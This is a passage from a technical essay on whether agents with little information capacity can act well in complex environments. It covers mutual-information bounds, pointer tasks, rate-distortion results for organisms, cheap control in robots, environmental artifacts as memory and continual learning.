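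The choice of prior affects the conclusion even more. A second kind of music box might fall silent only if the regulator sends it a copy of the box's tune. A regulator that does this shares about 1,000 bits with the box. Under Ruffini's prior, this pair has about the same weight as the first kind of box with a held button, because the shared tune counts only once in K(W,R). An observer who hears silence can't tell from Δ which pair is more likely. If the observer instead assumes that world and regulator arose independently, the tune counts twice, and a regulator that happens to contain it becomes less likely by a factor of about 2^1000. Silence is then strong evidence for a simple regulator that contains almost no information about the tune.

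## Do small agents act almost independently of a complex world?

The claim that a small agent acts almost independently of a complex world seems to be an inference that readers draw rather than a published theorem. They reason that if an agent's capacity stays at 10 bits while its world grows from a thousand bits of entropy to a billion, its actions become almost independent of the world, so it can achieve almost nothing. The writers who come closest to this make weaker claims. Demski and Garrabrant say that an embedded agent can't store an accurate and detailed model of its world, which doesn't imply that it ignores the world. Vardhan, who described a model of agents with finite memory on an AI forum, writes that the environment may be arbitrarily complex but reaches such an agent only through a finite set of observation symbols. Even an agent with just two symbols can respond differently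 to each.

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) derives that agents act almost independently of the world when their capacity is low. Each agent has a prior policy, which is a default mix of actions, and the divergence of its actual policy from this default, averaged over world states, must stay below a limit. If the limit is close to zero, the action contains little information about the world. *Choice at Finite Capacity* similarly calls the agent at the lowest capacity a "creature of habit" that simply follows its default, and neither statement refers to the size of the world.

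The claim that a small agent acts almost independently of a complex world could mean that its action contains only a tiny share of the world's information, that the action is almost independent of most parts of the world taken one at a time, or that the action is nearly useless. Only the first is true in every large world.

### A tiny share of the world's information

The share of the world's entropy that an agent's actions reflect is I(W;A)/H(W), which is at most C/H(W), where C is the agent's capacity. If the agent has 10 bits of capacity and the world has a million bits of entropy, the share is at most one part in 100,000. With capacity fixed, it goes to zero as the world's entropy grows.

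The share does not measure how well an agent performs. The correctly wired thermostat's action carries the one bit there is to know about the weather, so its share is 100%. If we also count a million coin tosses in another town as part of its world, the share drops to about one in a million, but the thermostat still keeps the house at 20 °C every day.

An agent's reward can depend on how many bits of information its actions carry about the world, even if those bits are a tiny share of the world's information. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learning algorithm that penalises mutual information between states and actions. The experiment varied the penalty and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. Policies with more mutual information earned more reward. Adding a million irrelevant variables to the states would have made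 the same policies' share of the world's information far smaller without changing their reward.

The bacterium *E. coli* navigates using very few bits of information. Wentworth explains in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that it tries to swim towards higher concentrations of sugar, but its measurements are extremely noisy at that scale, so it follows the trend over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Each choice between swimming and tumbling carries at most one bit of information about the surrounding water.

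A tiny share doesn't even make the action nearly independent of the world as a whole. A standard measure of distance from independence is

δ = ½ Σ |p(w,a) − p(w)p(a)|,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. It is zero if the action is independent of the world and always less than 1. Suppose a policy without randomness uses m actions equally often. In any given state the agent is certain to take one particular action, which a blind agent with the same habits would take with probability 1/m. The distance is therefore 1 − 1/m. For 1,024 actions, or 10 bits, that is 0.999, whether the world has a thousand bits of entropy or a billion.

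### Almost independent of most parts

The claim about parts has a proof, if the parts are independent of each other. Let W consist of n independent components W₁…Wₙ. Then the separate mutual informations sum to at most C:

Σ I(Wᵢ;A) ≤ I(W;A) ≤ C.

Because the components are independent, H(W) = Σ H(Wᵢ). Once the action is known, the uncertainty about the whole is at most the sum of the uncertainties about the parts, so H(W|A) ≤ Σ H(Wᵢ|A). Subtracting the inequality from the equality gives I(W;A) ≥ Σ I(Wᵢ;A).

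Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts bits into distance. Write δᵢ for the action's distance from independence of component i alone. The inequality states that

δᵢ ≤ √(I(Wᵢ;A) ln 2 / 2).

An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so

average δᵢ ≤ √(C ln 2 / 2n).

For C = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this is 0.0019. Suppose someone sees one component and one action and must guess whether they come from the same occasion or from two unrelated ones, when both are equally likely. Averaged over the components, the best possible guesser would be right only about 50.1% of the time.

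The limit applies to the average distance, so individual components can exceed it. For example, the agent could copy ten fair bits exactly and ignore the other 999,990. But at most 1,000 of the million components can each share 0.01 bits or more with its action. The agent could also spread its capacity evenly by dividing a million fair bits into ten groups and reporting the more common value in each. The average distance is then 0.0013, about two thirds of the limit, and the action depends very slightly on every bit.

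### Parts that vary together

The bound fails when the components are correlated. Let the world be a million copies of one fair bit, and let the action copy that bit. The action then shares a full bit with every component, for a total of a million bits from a capacity of one. Its distance from independence is 0.5 for each component, where the formula would have allowed 0.0006. For correlated components, the same proof gives a weaker inequality,

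Σ I(Wᵢ;A) ≤ C + [Σ H(Wᵢ) − H(W)],

in which the bracket measures how much the components overlap. With n copies of one bit the overlap is n − 1 bits, so the sum can reach n.

A small agent can also share information with every component of a world that has high entropy. A world of exact copies has only one bit of entropy, so it arguably isn't complex. If each of the million copies has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, however, the world has about 469,000 bits of entropy, and an agent that reports the more common value still shares 0.53 bits with each copy. Weather is somewhat like this. A cold front lowers the temperature across a whole region, so a heater that responds to one thermometer also correlates with thousands of others.

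The result also depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose the world consists of n independent fair bits and the action indicates whether the number of ones is odd. The action is independent of each bit, and even of any n − 1 of them together, although all n together determine it. We can also describe the same world by its first n − 1 bits plus one bit for whether the total is odd. These are again n independent fair bits, but the action is an exact copy of the last one.

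### A pointer to the bit that matters

An agent can perform perfectly even when its action is almost independent of each component of the world. For example, a world might consist of 1,024 fair bits and a pointer, a random 10-bit number that names one of them. The agent earns a point if its action matches the named bit. It reads the pointer and copies the named bit, so it uses 11 of the world's 1,034 bits. It is always right, whereas an agent that observes nothing is right half the time.

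Now compare its action with any single one of the 1,024 bits. The pointer names that bit with probability 1/1,024, and then the two always match. Otherwise they match half the time. The overall chance of a match is

1/2 + 1/2,048 ≈ 50.05%,

which corresponds to about 7 × 10⁻⁷ bits of mutual information. The action shares nothing with the pointer alone, because whichever bit the pointer names is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Adding up all the components gives only about 0.0007 bits, yet the action carries a full bit about the world as a whole.

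A researcher who compared the agent's actions with one of the bits would need about four million trials before the rate of agreement exceeded 50% by twice its standard error. With fewer trials, the researcher might well conclude that the agent ignored its world. If the researcher also recorded the pointer, a few dozen trials would show that the agent copies whichever bit the pointer names.

Making the world bigger hardly affects this agent. If the world has 2^20 bits (about a million), the agent needs to read 21 bits instead of 11 and is still always right, while its action shares only about 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits of information with any single bit of the world. Its policy must suit the environment law, because the agent has to treat the pointer as a pointer, but the policy-counting bound on such designs doesn't make the action less dependent on the state.

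Even an action that is nearly independent of the whole world can be valuable. Suppose a fire breaks out on one day in a thousand and a smoke alarm sounds on exactly those days. Its action carries about 0.011 bits per day, and its distance from independence is 0.002, but its value depends on how much harm a fire would do. On the day of a fire, the alarm's behaviour diverges from its default by 10 bits, even though its average divergence is close to zero. *Systems of bounded rational agents* concludes that an agent with such a low average must stay close to its default in all world states, which is too strong for rare states.

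Complete independence needn't be a handicap either, as with the regulator that silences a music box by always holding its mute button.

### When small agents really can do little

The argument from near-independence to poor performance works if reward is spread evenly over many independent components. Suppose the reward is the average of n terms, each between 0 and 1, and each term depends only on the action and one component. If two distributions are a distance δᵢ apart, the average value of such a term can differ between them by at most δᵢ. Compare the agent with a blind counterpart that takes each action just as often. The agent's advantage in reward is at most the average of the δᵢ, so

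advantage ≤ √(C ln 2 / 2n).

Matching n fair bits is a task of this kind, and the best possible agent comes very close to the bound when C/n is small. With a capacity of 10 bits for a million fair coin tosses, no agent can be right more than 50.19% of the time.

The pointer task is not limited by the bound because each point depends jointly on the pointer and a bit, so the order in which the agent learns them is crucial. Suppose the agent sees the 1,024 bits before the pointer and can keep only 10 bits of memory about them. When it chooses what to store, the pointer is equally likely to select any of the bits. This is the matching problem again, and the agent will be wrong at least 44% of the time.

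Reward can also be uneven. If component i accounts for a share vᵢ of the total reward, the same reasoning gives the bound with n replaced by

1 / Σ vᵢ²,

which acts as the effective number of components. If one component accounts for half the reward, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth and so on, this number is about 3, however many components follow. In the example from Arumugam and Van Roy of an agent that acts in many worlds at once, the nth world pays at most 1/n. If there are 1,000 such worlds, the effective number is only 34. (The bits in their example concern the worlds' laws and not their present states, but the weighting works the same way.)

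The argument that people will lose control of a growing AI system depends on the same kind of spread. A team that must answer 600 unrelated and equally important questions an hour faces something close to the matching task. If a few questions matter far more than the rest and the team can tell which, it is more like the agent with the pointer.

"Nearly useless" can be misleading even where the bound applies, because the bound limits the average advantage per component. The limit on the total advantage, √(C n ln 2 / 2), grows with the number of components, n. With 10 bits for a million tosses, an agent can get at most about 1,860 more tosses right than by guessing, and the agent that reports ten majorities gets about 1,260 more. With 100 million tosses, the limit per toss is ten times smaller but the limit on the total is ten times larger, so if every correct answer pays a dollar, ten bits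 are worth more in the larger world.

### Do complex goals need matching complexity?

According to an older argument from 1990s research on multi-agent systems, agents can achieve complex goals only if either they or their environment is comparably complex. This argument is based on the principle that complexity is conserved. In *Travels with my Ant*, Stewart (1997) uses "conservation of complexity" to mean the view that simple rules imply simple behaviour. He thinks a comfortable picture of science encourages this view. The multi-agent argument is not a claim that small agents act independently of the world, and whether it is correct depends on what "complex" means.

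If complexity means K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, a version of the argument is easy to prove. Suppose the goal is to produce a particular string y, and a deterministic agent R and world W produce it in T steps. Anyone who has both programs and knows T can print y by running them, so

K(y) ≤ K(W) + K(R) + K(T) + a constant.

Suppose y is a random string of 1,000 bits. If the agent's program has 30 bits and T and the constant are small, nearly all the rest must come from the world. If the world contains a book in which y is printed, a short program can copy y from it. So a complex environment can help a small agent reach a complex goal.

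The inequality places almost no constraint on a regulator, whose goal is usually a simple outcome such as a constant temperature. Some forum summaries of Ashby's law make the stronger claim that a system can remain stable only if it has more internal states than the external states it encounters. The rainwater tank with the overflow pipe is a counterexample, since its regulator does nothing. Ashby's law itself concerns the number of responses rather than the number of internal states.

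If "complex" just means that something looks irregular, the conservation principle is false. Langton's ant is a simple program that moves around a grid of squares, all white at the start. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. Its track looks disorderly for about 10,000 steps, then settles into a repeating pattern. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) compares Shannon's measure with Kolmogorov complexity (K), and the track is simple by both. Its entropy is zero because the rule and the starting grid determine every step, and its K is low because a short program can reproduce it.

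Herbert Simon, on the other hand, hypothesised in *The Psychology of Thinking* that a real ant is quite simple as a behaving system, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour largely reflects its environment. He considered this an empirical question, which could be tested by seeing whether a few simple properties account for what ants do. If he is right and the ant's rule involves no chance, all the entropy in its path comes from its surroundings. A path of 20 turns, each equally likely to go left or right and independent of the others, then carries 20 bits about those surroundings. So a simple agent that behaves in complicated ways may depend very closely on its environment.

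An environment can also store information for an agent. Vardhan points out that if the environment records an agent's actions and later shows them to it, the two together can do things that the agent's finite memory alone would not allow. Langton's ant, for example, keeps track only of the direction it faces, and the grid stores everything else. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations, which it calls artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see paths in their surroundings needed less memory to learn a policy that performed well. The capacity limit still applies to what such an agent reads at each step, but the rest of the record can stay in the environment until the agent needs it.

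## How small agents can still act well in large environments

An agent needs more capacity as its environment grows if new states keep requiring new responses, but not if it can safely treat most new states like ones it already handles. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2017) worked out when each case occurs in a model of an organism that uses resources for every bit it perceives.

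### When harmless mistakes keep pace with the world

The organism's world has N equally likely states. Its senses turn the actual state into a percept, which is effectively a guess at the state, and it acts as if the guess were right. A correct guess has no penalty, and Marzen and DeDeo draw the penalty for each possible mistake independently at random. Mistaking a tiger for a bush might carry a large penalty, while mistaking it for a lion might carry almost none. The penalty serves as the distortion, so the rate-distortion function R(D) is the minimum number of bits the percept must carry about the state to keep the average penalty at or below D.

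Suppose the penalties follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small penalties are more common than large ones. An organism with 100 percepts could assign each state to the percept with the lowest penalty. The lowest of 100 such penalties is 0.01 on average, so the organism loses 1% of what it would lose by guessing at random. It needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, whether its world has a thousand states or a billion. With 1,000 percepts, it needs about 10 bits and loses 0.1%.

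Marzen and DeDeo get the same figures from a more general argument. Call one state a synonym of another if mistaking the second for the first costs at most D, and let the organism pick its percept at random from the synonyms of the actual state. If P is the share of penalties that are at most D, each state has about NP synonyms. The percept then carries at most

log₂ N − log₂(NP) = log₂(1/P)

bits about the state. N cancels because the synonyms multiply as fast as the states. When D is 0.01, a state has about 10 synonyms in a world of a thousand states and about 10,000 in a world of a million, so the percept narrows down the possibilities by a factor of 100 in both. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to searching the web. As the web grows, a query returns more pages, but people don't need more keywords to find something satisfactory.

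These figures are upper limits, and the simulations settled well below them. For very large N, the formula for the policy that best trades off loss against information gives exact values of about 5.2 bits for a 1% loss and 8.5 bits for a 0.1% loss. Replacing the exponential distribution with one in which extreme penalties are much more common doesn't change the pattern, because the upper limit depends only on how common the small penalties are.

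Now add 1 to every penalty, so that even the mildest mistake costs something. Marzen and DeDeo call the smallest penalty for any mistake the minimal confound, d_min. With 100 percepts the average loss is now about 1.01, and an organism can get below 1 only if it often identifies the state exactly. To keep its loss at some D below d_min, it can be wrong with probability at most e = D/d_min. Someone who knows the percept, and also learns whether it is wrong, has at most N − 1 states left to choose from when it is wrong. Therefore

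R(D) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h is the binary entropy. For large N this is roughly (1 − D/d_min) log₂ N, so it grows in proportion to the entropy of the world. In the paper's preprint, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) also derive an upper limit of the same form, with the average penalty in place of d_min. For D = 0.5 and an average penalty of 2, an organism needs between 9 and 14 bits in a world of a million states, and between 19 and 29 bits in a world of a trillion.

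As the number of environmental states grows, the information capacity needed for perception levels off in what Marzen and DeDeo call the low-fidelity regime, where D is above d_min, and keeps rising in the high-fidelity regime, where D is below d_min. They expect natural selection to push organisms towards the boundary between the two regimes. An organism in the high-fidelity regime has to process information more and more efficiently as the states multiply, and if it can't improve fast enough, it does better to accept more mistakes. It should end up barely able to tell apart the things that are least harmful to confuse, which they call poised perception.

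Predators gain little from telling toxic species apart, so harmless prey that mimic a toxic species should need to resemble it only about as closely as toxic species resemble each other. A greater diversity of equally toxic species should therefore allow less accurate mimicry.

### From random penalties to real organisms

The evidence for all this comes from mathematics and simulations with at most a few hundred states. Marzen and DeDeo suggest a laboratory test in which people would train on increasingly hard distinctions with varying rewards, but they report no data from organisms.

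Independent random penalties are a strong assumption, because they imply that any 100 responses will include a nearly ideal one for almost every situation. That is false when a response has many parts and each has to fit. If the state is 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the best of 100 fixed guesses still gets about 46% of the tosses wrong. As the number of tosses grows, the share of sequences within a given error rate below 50% shrinks exponentially, so the number of acceptable responses grows more slowly than the number of states.

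Marzen and DeDeo point out another exception. If the state is a Gaussian quantity with variance σ² and the penalty is the squared error, R(D) is ½ log₂(σ²/D) whenever D is below σ². This grows as the range of the quantity widens, because the values close enough to count as synonyms become a smaller share of the total. Penalties can be somewhat correlated without causing this growth, as long as the number of synonyms stays proportional to N. So the capacity an agent needs depends less on the size of its environment than on whether this proportion holds.

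Real environments can also be easier than random ones. A rabbit that can only flee, freeze or feed needs at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information to choose each action, however many kinds of predator there are. The sharp threshold at d_min, the smallest penalty, is also doubtful because it requires d_min to stay the same as the world grows. If new species include closer and closer matches for old ones, d_min falls towards zero and the high-fidelity regime disappears.

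The model also leaves out what the organism must know about the environment's law. An organism with 100 percepts needs a table that assigns every state to a percept. Because the penalties are random, the table has no pattern and takes about 6.6 bits per state, or 6.6 million bits for a million states. As the number of states N grows, the organism's information about the present state stays constant, but the information its policy encodes about the law grows in proportion to N. Marzen and DeDeo acknowledge that they neglect the resources needed for processing by letting the organism look up its percepts.

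Sensing can also become more demanding, as in the pointer task, where an agent in a larger world has to read more bits to find the one that matters. The rate-distortion bound still holds in the model, but R(D) need not rise with H(W). People often assume that it does when they argue that small agents must fail in large worlds.

### A body that leaves less to control

A small controller can also be enough because the body and its surroundings rule out most behaviours. The passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs, walks down a slope with no controller because gravity and the shape of the legs produce its steps. Robotics researchers call this cheap design. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) measures how much control a given body leaves to its controller.

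Their basic agent has no memory. It receives a sensor reading s and picks an action a with probability π(a|s), so the world moves from state w to state w′ with probability

P(w′|w) = Σ p(s|w) π(a|s) p(w′|w,a),

where the sum runs over all readings and actions. Two policies that give the same value of P for every pair of states produce the same behaviour, and the agent needs only one of them. The "embodied behavior dimension" d is the number of independent ways in which a change of policy can change P.

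Suppose an agent has four possible sensor readings and three actions. Its policy has eight free numbers, two for each reading. If two of the actions always have the same effect, at most four of those numbers matter, so d is at most 4. Redundant sensors also reduce what a policy has to specify. In one example, an agent in a maze has two eyes that detect nearby walls. Each eye can give eight values, which would allow 64 combinations, but the eyes partly respond to the same walls, and only 15 combinations occur across the maze's 400 locations.

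Montúfar and colleagues apply the measure to a simple kind of neural network, the conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a single layer of hidden units between its inputs and outputs. If |S| is the number of sensor readings that actually occur, a network with

|S| + d − 1

hidden units can produce every behaviour in question as accurately as desired. This formula doesn't contain the number of world states, so the network need not grow with the world unless the agent encounters more kinds of reading or its actions gain more distinct effects.

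The formula was tested on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. The sensors reported each joint's angle as one of 16 values, so about 280 trillion combined readings were possible, and the controller chose target angles with the same precision. A network able to represent every policy for this robot would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units, according to the paper's general lower limit. However, while the robot walked with a standard insect-like gait, 63 readings accounted for 80% of the recorded data, and d was 3. The formula then gives 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units.

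The researchers trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units and measured how far each one walked in 30 seconds. The best networks approached the original gait's 20.6 metres at around 65 hidden units, so the estimate was fairly close.

The agreement is less exact than it looks. The figure of 63 depends on the decision to keep 80% of the data, though the researchers made that decision before they saw the results. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of units, not necessarily the smallest. The test covered one gait. According to the published version of *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, the method isn't yet directly applicable to animals, because it requires good estimates of how their sensors and actions work and because these networks are unrealistic models of brains.

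The original gait came from a program that moved the joints through a fixed cycle without using any sensors. It needed a clock to determine which movement came next. The trained networks had no clock and instead used the position of the legs, which showed how far through the cycle the robot was.

Cheap control relaxes the policy-counting bound's assumption that every environment law is equally likely. A body that makes many policies equivalent gives the law much structure, so a design with few policies can include a good one. The limits on information about the state still apply. With 63 possible readings, the robot's actions can carry at most about 6 bits per step about its surroundings. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem also still holds. The order a passive walker maintains without sensing counts towards B, the entropy a blind policy can remove.

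### Leaving the past in the environment

A walker who leaves footprints in snow can follow them back instead of remembering the way. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some particular, different observation earlier. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded corner, she can infer that she saw the page unfolded before.

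The paper's theorem states that a history containing an artifact can lose one observation without becoming a worse guide to the next one. Let H be the history, X the earlier observation that the artifact reveals, and H′ the history without X. The mutual information between H and the next observation splits into two parts:

I(next; H) = I(next; H′) + I(next; X | H′).

The artifact is still in H′ and determines X, so the last term is zero.

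The proof assumes that the artifact shows when the earlier observation occurred, but the definition requires only that it occurred at some point. A folded corner doesn't show Alice how many days ago she folded it. If the number of days affects what she will see next, she may not be able to drop the earlier observation. The theorem also shortens the list of observations without reducing its entropy, since anything that H′ determines adds no uncertainty. The agent gains a choice between remembering a fact and looking again, as in Fox and Tishby's model.

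In the paper's experiments, agents learned to find a hidden goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agents could see neither the goal nor the walls. The simplest agents used between 16 and 576 adjustable weights for each action. Some could see a path drawn on the floor. Here is the average total reward over 30 runs:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
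| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights that could not. Deep neural networks also benefited from seeing the path, but by less.

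The paper counts an agent as having moved memory into the environment if it does at least as well as a larger agent that sees no path. Agents with 256 weights passed this test even with their own fading trails, because they earned more than 400-weight agents without a path. That comparison is weak, since 400-weight agents earned less than 256-weight agents when neither had a path. Comparing agents of the same size is fairer, and the trail raised the reward of 256-weight agents by about 11%.

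These experiments also probably don't measure memory of the past. The agents acted only on what they saw at that moment, and their weights stored which moves lead to reward, which is knowledge of the environment's law. The researchers drew the fixed paths, so those paths didn't record anything the agents had done. Landmarks and random paths helped most of the larger agents too, probably by making places easier to tell apart. The researchers reduced the number of weights by cropping the image, so the smallest agents also had the narrowest view. The experiments therefore show that a well-marked environment allows a simpler policy. Only the agents with fading trails used marks they had made.

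Artifacts, or marks in the environment, can hold information about an agent's past that the agent would otherwise have to keep in memory. The limits on its memory and sensor still apply, because the marks are part of the present state of the world and the agent has to read them like anything else.

### Replacing what the agent knows

An agent whose memory cannot hold everything it will ever need can keep replacing what it knows. Under the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may do best to keep adapting instead of settling on one solution.

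Suppose the monthly temperature in a town follows the same smooth cycle every year, between 5 and 25 °C, and an agent that can store only one number has to predict it. The best fixed prediction is 15 °C, with a typical error of 7.1 degrees. If the agent instead stores the latest month's temperature and predicts the same for the next month, its typical error is 3.7 degrees. An agent with a calendar and room for all twelve temperatures could predict them perfectly and stop learning, but the smaller agent has to keep learning even though the cycle never changes. Its method works only because neighbouring months are similar. If each month's temperature were drawn at random from the same twelve values, predicting last month's temperature would give a typical error of 10 degrees, which is worse than always predicting 15 °C.

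In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues make the agent part of its environment, whereas earlier work on the hypothesis limited the agent from outside, for example by capping its memory. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent. Any such patch is smaller than the grid, and there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce.

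They propose to measure an agent's ability to keep adapting by its interactivity. With K again standing for the length of the shortest program that prints something, and "behaviour" covering both inputs and outputs, the definition is

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where the future covers a set number of steps. If an agent's next 1,000 outputs are all zeros, both terms are small and interactivity is close to zero. If they are fresh coin tosses, both terms are about 1,000 bits and cancel out. Interactivity is high only if the future is complicated but predictable from the past.

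Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity sets upper and lower limits on its maximum interactivity. For example, if an agent with n bits of memory observes only its own outputs, the current contents of that memory determine everything it will do. A program can therefore print the agent's future outputs from those n bits and a description of the agent's rules, so interactivity can't be much above n. An agent that stores a random sequence and keeps replaying it can come close to n.

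The replaying agent also shows a weakness in the definition, because it scores highly without learning anything. So could a device with a single internal state that repeatedly received the same long random broadcast. Its future inputs would be complicated but predictable, which would make its interactivity high even though it had adapted to nothing. Lewandowski and colleagues use the word "thesis" for the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt, to mark it as speculative.

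The experiments use a practical version of the measure that does require learning. It compares two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one that stops learning now and one that continues, and scores the agent by how much lower the second one's errors are. An agent scores well if it keeps doing things that it can't yet predict but can soon learn to predict. An agent that stops learning is provably suboptimal by this measure, though this is almost built into the definition, since the two predictors are then identical.

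In the experiments, the agent again observed only its own actions. A deep network chose the actions to maximise interactivity, while a simple linear predictor learned to forecast them. Deep linear networks, in which each layer only forms weighted sums, sustained their interactivity. Their actions followed a slowly changing wave that a linear rule could predict for a short time but not indefinitely. Making these networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a lot. Networks with standard ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

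This collapse comes from the difficulty of learning continually, which is a separate limit from the number of bits an agent can hold. Capacity can't explain it, because a ReLU network with twice as many units per layer can compute anything a linear network can. The task had no outside world and no reward other than interactivity, so it doesn't show how much continual learning would help an agent that has to track a real environment.

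A large environment doesn't by itself make continual learning necessary. A thermostat in an infinite universe can keep a house at 20 °C for years with the same switching rule. Continual learning helps when the useful part of the law governing the environment doesn't fit in the agent's memory and the agent needs different pieces of it at different times. The agent can then replace pieces as its needs change instead of storing them all at once, but a memory of n bits still holds at most n bits at any moment. Its sensor also has to deliver each new piece before the agent needs it, so the limits on how fast an agent can take in information still apply.
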